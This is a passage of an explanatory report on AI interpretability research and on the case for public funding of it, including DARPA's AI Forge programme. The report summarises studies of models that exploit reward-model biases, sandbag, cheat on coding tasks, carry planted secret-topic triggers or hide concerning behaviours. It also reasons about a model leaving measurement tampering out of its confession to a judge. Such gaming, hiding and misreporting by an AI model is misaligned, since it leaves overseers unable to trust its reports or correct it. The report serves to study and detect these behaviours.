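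With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the responses that fitted one of the biases and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. Without it, the model flagged none. Some reviews gave a reason, for example that the model had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favoured such details. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the same biased responses from the text alone, so flagging many of them didn't require inside knowledge of the model.

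### Describing what fine-tuning changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from the original. They first created thousands of fine-tuned models, each with a known change. Keeping these models fixed, they then trained one shared adapter so that each model, with the adapter on, gave a high probability to the correct description of its own change. They used the same kind of loss as Li, Guo and colleagues.

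In one experiment, each model had a secret topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others by asking each one what topic it had been trained on. In another experiment, each model had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline the stories were based on. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 1 to 5.

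| Adapter | Secret topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on its own task but was almost useless on the other. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test models. They suggest that a model can find the topic by producing some of the hidden behaviour, while finding the code would require working backwards from the behaviour to the input that triggers it.

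In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and a much wider range of planted behaviours, which improved generalisation. They tested the adapter on 56 models that had learned to hide a concerning behaviour. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

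They also tried the adapter on the Llama model that exploits invented biases. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but as with the confessions about sandbagging, it left out the purpose, never reporting that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. The adapter also often made models report behaviours they didn't have, mostly ones from its own training data.

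### What a planted fact can show

Planting a fact is useful because researchers then know the right answer before they ask. Goel and colleagues point out that creating two models with a known difference is much easier than discovering how two existing models differ. Their questions also don't hint at the secret topic, so a model that names it must be using information from its changed weights.

But a planted fact may be unusually easy to report. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) indicates that training on a narrow subject can leave obvious signs in a model's activations. Ordinary training, by contrast, changes many behaviours at once, and nobody has a complete list of them.

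An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that older behaviours are harder to report. The model described a behaviour in 22 to 26% of its replies when they planted it after training the adapter, but in 8 to 10% when it had been in the model from the start. If the reflux model's habit of agreeing with patients came from its general training, it would be more like the second case.

Planting a trait in a model also doesn't show which other traits the model lacks. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that researchers had not trained it to have, each on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two Qwen models admitted to each trait at most once. The study counts these admissions as false, but one of the traits was making up citations, which language models sometimes do without being trained to, so some of the admissions could be true.

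*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes clearer false confessions. A control model with no planted quirk confessed to specific, bad-sounding goals, and the details depended largely on the question it was asked. An auditor who didn't know what the researchers had planted could easily have believed these confessions.

### Unrecognised errors and mistaken judges

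A model can't knowingly confess to an error it hasn't recognised. OpenAI found that almost all unreported failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about deliberate lying, but it also means that confessions are least useful for honest mistakes. If nothing in the reflux model's processing indicates that the patient's remark mattered, rewarding honesty won't supply that information.

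Li, Phuong and Tan separated honesty from accuracy by using hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. After they trained it to say that its wrong answers were wrong, it mostly stopped disclosing hidden objectives in later tests, but much of the disclosure returned when they trained it to say that those answers were right, as it apparently believed. This suggests that the model mainly learned to report what it believed, which does not help when the belief is wrong.

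The other main objection is that the judge can be wrong. Barak and colleagues reply that the judge only has to make honesty the easier way to earn the reward. A model that exploited a test can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The word-count experiment supports this: the confessions became more accurate even though their judge was as bad at counting as the grader.

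That experiment involved a fault that is easy to check once someone points it out. Suppose instead that the model has tampered with a complicated measurement. The judge would notice an omission only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account and mark it down 5% of the time. The model would score higher by confessing to a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering. Asking for more detail wouldn't help if the judge couldn't tell that something was missing.

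Developers could plant faults that the judge knows about in advance and reward the model for reporting them. They would still have to hope that the model also reports other hidden faults, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

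## The case for funding the research

Confessions, activation descriptions and trained explainers all still make mistakes that nobody can reliably catch. Fixing this costs money, and the argument that governments and charities should provide it rests on five claims:

1. Some high-stakes uses of AI need reasons that people can check.
2. Present explanations are not reliable enough for those uses.
3. Companies will not do enough of the research on their own.
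4. More money would produce progress.
5. Explanation research is a better use of the money than other work on AI safety.

A funder has to accept all five. Someone who doubts only the last should still spend the money on something else.

### AI Forge

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched it as AI Forge on June 1, 2026, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models. The program pays university teams and aims to give them access to the models and computing power of leading AI companies.

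The guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*, defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. Its five interpretability challenges ask researchers to:

- find the internal causes of a model's behaviour
- trace failures that develop over many steps, without looking inside the model
- automate explanations
- explain the actions of agents
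- evaluate AI systems that do scientific research

DARPA wants automated explanations because experts can't analyse every model by hand, and it wants each explanation to suit the user's job. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much, so the explanations need continuous checking. For the reflux model, a doctor might get a sentence about the patient's remark, and an engineer a list of the cases where such remarks changed the diagnosis. Both explanations should match what happens when someone deletes the remark and runs the model again.

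The official notice, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" that last up to a year, with several awards a year. Its purpose was to gather information about universities' research abilities, not to offer money. The first round of applications had a lower cap of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website.

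Other funders offer less per project or spread the money over more time. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, offered $300,000 to $1 million in its 2026 call for interpretability research. In Britain, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million for a wider range of safety work. A US defence award gives a team from five universities $7.5 million over five years (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The team plans to combine machine learning with logical rules, and one hoped-for benefit is AI that can explain how it reaches its conclusions. The award averages $1.5 million a year for the whole team, as much as a single AI Forge project could get in the first round.

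AI Forge has no published results yet. Nearly 130 universities responded to the notice, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. By late August 2026, the first round of applications had closed, and GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects. DARPA's page still listed no awards in late October.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives a new list of nine challenges for the second round, down from 15. The two for interpretability are now to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. Automated explanation no longer has its own challenge, though a team could still propose it as a way to find causes. DARPA had always planned to revise the challenges every six months, but each project runs for a year, so this revision came before any team could have finished one.

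### Do high-stakes uses need reasons?

Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because experience showed that they were effective. A hospital could take the same approach to the reflux model by testing it on thousands of patients and counting its mistakes. If the model made very few, a reason for each diagnosis might add little.

A clinical trial of a diagnostic model shows only how the model does on average, for patients like those in the trial. A doctor can't learn from it whether the next patient is an exception, or whether the model will be as accurate at a clinic where more patients suggest their own diagnosis. Trials can also miss rare failures. If a failure affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including one. A faithful explanation of the model's output could help in all these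 situations.

According to DARPA's guide, national security is demanding because decisions can be a matter of life and death and systems may act faster than people can supervise them. That speed is a reason not to rely on explanations of individual decisions, since nobody could read one in time to stop the action. Explanations could still help an operator decide beforehand where to use the system, or help an investigator afterwards. While the system is running, limits on what it can do are more useful.

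The law sometimes requires reasons for a decision, however accurate the system behind it is. US lenders must tell applicants the specific reasons for refusing them credit. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court decided that people in this position can ask which procedure and principles the credit assessor actually used on their data.

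The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result; handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A company can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by running the model again. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems significantly affect them, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

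These laws lead companies to produce explanations, but not necessarily faithful ones. An applicant can't see inside the bank's model, and a regulator may not be able to tell whether the reason the bank gives determined the decision or only sounds plausible. Even when that reason is correct, the main reason for the same decision can change when the bank retrains its model. Research on how to check explanations would make these laws easier to enforce.

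### Are present explanations too unreliable?

This is the best supported of the five claims. Models often omit misleading hints from their final responses, and small models without special training are poor at predicting the effect of removing a hint. Natural language autoencoders produce false claims, and nobody can directly check their claims about what a model believes.

Some explanations are reliable enough for a particular use, though. A bank can check a counterfactual about one applicant's income by running the model a few times. The StarCraft players learned when to use their agent from explanations of its past moves. The evidence therefore supports research on questions that people can't easily answer by rerunning the model, such as "Why did you do that?" when the user doesn't know which cause to suspect.

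### Would companies do the work anyway?

According to DARPA's guide, private industry underfunds the challenges in AI Forge because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". But investors have put a lot of money into interpretability. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding and changing models, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A release from the Department of War (the defence department's current name), which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge without stating the period. Goodfire raised almost four times that amount in one round.

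AI companies do much of the research themselves. Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, and OpenAI developed confessions. Both published their methods, and Anthropic also released models and code. Their work strongly suggests that explanation research in general has at least some commercial value.

DARPA's claim is more convincing for needs specific to the military, such as running an agent across several levels of classified information. But few of the original interpretability challenges are unique to the military. A hospital, for example, also wants to know what caused a model's decision and whether an automated explanation is faithful.

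Representatives of eight leading AI companies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. Their agreement is good evidence that the problems matter, but weak evidence that companies wouldn't pay to solve them. Companies benefit from public research whether or not they would have done it themselves, and DARPA promotes AI Forge to them on its web page as a way to use the talent of leading universities.

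A better economic argument is that a company can't keep all the benefits of some kinds of research. If one laboratory develops a good test of faithfulness and publishes it, its competitors can use the test for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. AI Forge addresses this by requiring teams to share their results, preferably under an open-source licence.

Companies also have reasons not to examine their own products too closely. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but outsiders know about the decline only from OpenAI's own tests. A company is even less likely to pay for a test that may show its explanations are no better than a competitor's.

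The company Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and explainability in the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026). Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, argues that universities develop methods that others can inspect and verify. That is a reasonable argument for university research, but one funded student is little evidence that companies will pay for enough of it. A researcher who depends on a company for next year's funding may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it.

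Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, makes a different argument in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). He argues that some research is difficult to do without both the scale of a large company and the deep, specialised work of a university. This holds even if companies spend heavily on interpretability. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, while most academics have to work with smaller public models.

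Governments could also make the work more profitable. In 2025, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, recommended investing in interpretability research and favouring interpretable systems in federal purchasing. A company that expects to win contracts by providing faithful explanations will spend its own money on developing them. But the government would first need a good test of faithfulness, because without one it might choose the systems with the most fluent explanations instead.

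### Would more money produce progress?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against one large part of the field, the attempt to explain a model by identifying the small parts of its network and what each does. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour people can't usually work out from individual parts. A model can take up a terabyte of storage, and in their view an explanation short enough for a person to understand would probably leave out too much.

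Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and other methods attracted years of work and much enthusiasm but produced disappointing results. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders after they did worse than simpler methods on a practical task. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather researchers started from larger patterns in a model's representations and behaviour.

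An explanation can be useful without summarizing the whole network. A doctor needs to know that a patient's remark changed the model's diagnosis, which takes one sentence to explain. Anthropic's researchers traced Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian replies to badly translated training examples without a full account of the network.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability can't offer high reliability on its own but is worth having as one of several defences. This is a good reason to keep funding the research, though it doesn't justify promising that the research will make models safe.

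The objection also doesn't apply to the whole field, since confessions and predictions about edited prompts don't require anyone to understand the parts of a network. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the objection applies most to AI Forge's search for internal causes, and less to its tracing of failures from a system's behaviour.

Even if progress is possible, a lack of money may not be holding it back. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B autoencoder took 1.5 days on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $1,700. A university could therefore easily afford the computation for some important experiments, although this figure covers only one stage of one successful run and excludes the failed ones.

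Salaries are a much larger cost. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the $1.5 million cap in AI Forge's first round would pay for seven people for a year, and the smallest Schmidt Sciences grant would pay for one person for 18 months. Studies with doctors or other specialists also cost far more than asking another language model to judge the explanations, which may be one reason researchers run so few of these studies.

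Access to a model's activations can be hard to buy. AI Forge applicants can ask for computing time or credits to use models, but credits alone may only let researchers send prompts to a company's model and read its replies. They would need the company's cooperation to read or change the activations. If AI Forge persuades companies to provide that access, the access could matter more than the money.

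The one-year limit suits a field that changes quickly, but it makes some of the most useful work difficult. A team would have 12 months to build a method, recruit users, test the method with them and analyse the results. It could easily finish the method but run out of time for the user study. DARPA's earlier explainable AI program ran for four years.

More funding would probably produce more methods, as it has before, but whether it would also produce more reliable explanations depends on what funders ask for.

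### Is it a better purchase than other safety work?

Nobody has measured how much harm a million dollars of explanation research prevents compared with the same amount spent on other safety research. The results of individual studies are mixed.

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a line of guidance stopped models from cheating on programming tasks, without anyone having to read the models' activations or train them to explain themselves. Similarly, a hospital worried about patients' suggestions could have a program remove them before the message reaches the reflux model. This might discard some useful information, but the hospital could measure the loss in a trial.

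Developers can only apply such fixes once they know what to fix. They would remove patients' suggestions only if they already suspected that these affect the diagnosis, and the translation fault in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to guess from the model's replies alone. Explanations are most valuable when developers know that something is wrong but not why, or don't yet know that anything is wrong.

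Explanations are less valuable when a failure would be dangerous even if everyone understood it. DARPA's guide therefore treats control as a separate area of research, which includes sandboxes that restrict what an agent can do and systems that interrupt it. A good sandbox protects people even when nobody can explain the agent's behaviour. Explanations can still help with control, because investigators who know what triggers a failure can block the trigger without restricting everything else the agent does.

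AI Forge spreads its money over several areas, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about their relative value. The $40 million would fund 26 projects at the $1.5 million cap. If the money were divided equally among the four areas on the new list, interpretability would get six or seven projects, and fewer after computing and administration costs. The evidence supports spending on that scale, but not moving most safety funding to research on explanations.

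### New methods or better measurement

Researchers already have plenty of methods. Most of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed proposed a new one, and few included a user study. Many methods looked worse after proper testing. Saliency maps seemed convincing until Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and popular concept bottleneck designs seemed to use their concepts until Tapli and colleagues replaced those concepts with random strings.

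These two tests took little work compared with the years spent developing the methods, and they changed how researchers judged a whole group of those methods. Companies also have the least reason to share measurement work or to do it impartially, so public money would add most to their existing efforts there.

A funder could still spend too much on measurement. Tests are useful only if there are methods to compare, and developers soon learn to do well on a fixed test without improving anything else. A test can also favour the wrong method, as when retraining after deletion seemed to reward blurry saliency maps. Evaluators would have to keep changing their tests and let other researchers check them for faults.

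A funder could pay one team to plant causes in models and keep them secret, while other teams develop explanation methods and submit them for testing. DARPA's earlier program used the Naval Research Laboratory as its evaluator. In AI Forge, a governing council chooses the projects, and the teams demonstrate their results to it at the end. DARPA says it wants shared tools, common standards and verifiable benchmarks, but a demonstration can't replace an independent test because it lets a team choose examples that make its method look good.

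### What result would justify renewing a grant?

The Department of War is developing new measures for its own laboratories and affiliated research centres. According to the release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the measures should focus on outcomes, allow independent checks and avoid rewarding the amount of activity. These rules don't cover AI Forge grants but would suit them, because the number of papers or tools a team produces is weak evidence that its explanations are true.

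Suppose a team has built a system that explains why medical models make mistakes. An evaluator plants a different cause in each of 400 versions of a model and asks investigators to find it. For half of the versions the investigators see the system's explanations, and for the other half they don't. If they find 60% of the causes with explanations and 50% without, the standard error of the difference is

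√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The improvement of 10 percentage points is about twice the standard error, which is just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With 50 versions in each group, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and the same improvement would be weak evidence. The grant therefore has to pay for several hundred cases, or the funder can't tell whether a modest improvement is real.

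The evaluator should also compare the new system with fair alternatives. One group of investigators should see explanations from a strong model that has only read the conversations, because another model's explanations provided most of the benefit in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. Another group should be free to edit the prompts and rerun the model they are investigating. If either group does as well as the group with the new system, the system has added nothing for this task, however accurate it is. The models under investigation should include some with no planted cause, because Shenoy and colleagues' adapter often reported behaviours that the models didn't have.

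Success in explaining failures with planted causes would justify a second year of funding, which should test explanations of failures that arose in ordinary training. The early success might not carry over, because Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described a behaviour much less often when the behaviour had been in the model from the start. If the system is meant for doctors, the second year should also measure how often they follow right and wrong diagnoses, with and without the explanations.

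Funders should not give a team more money for a method that has failed such a test, but they should fund the evaluators who showed that it fails, because their work will have kept hospitals from relying on it.
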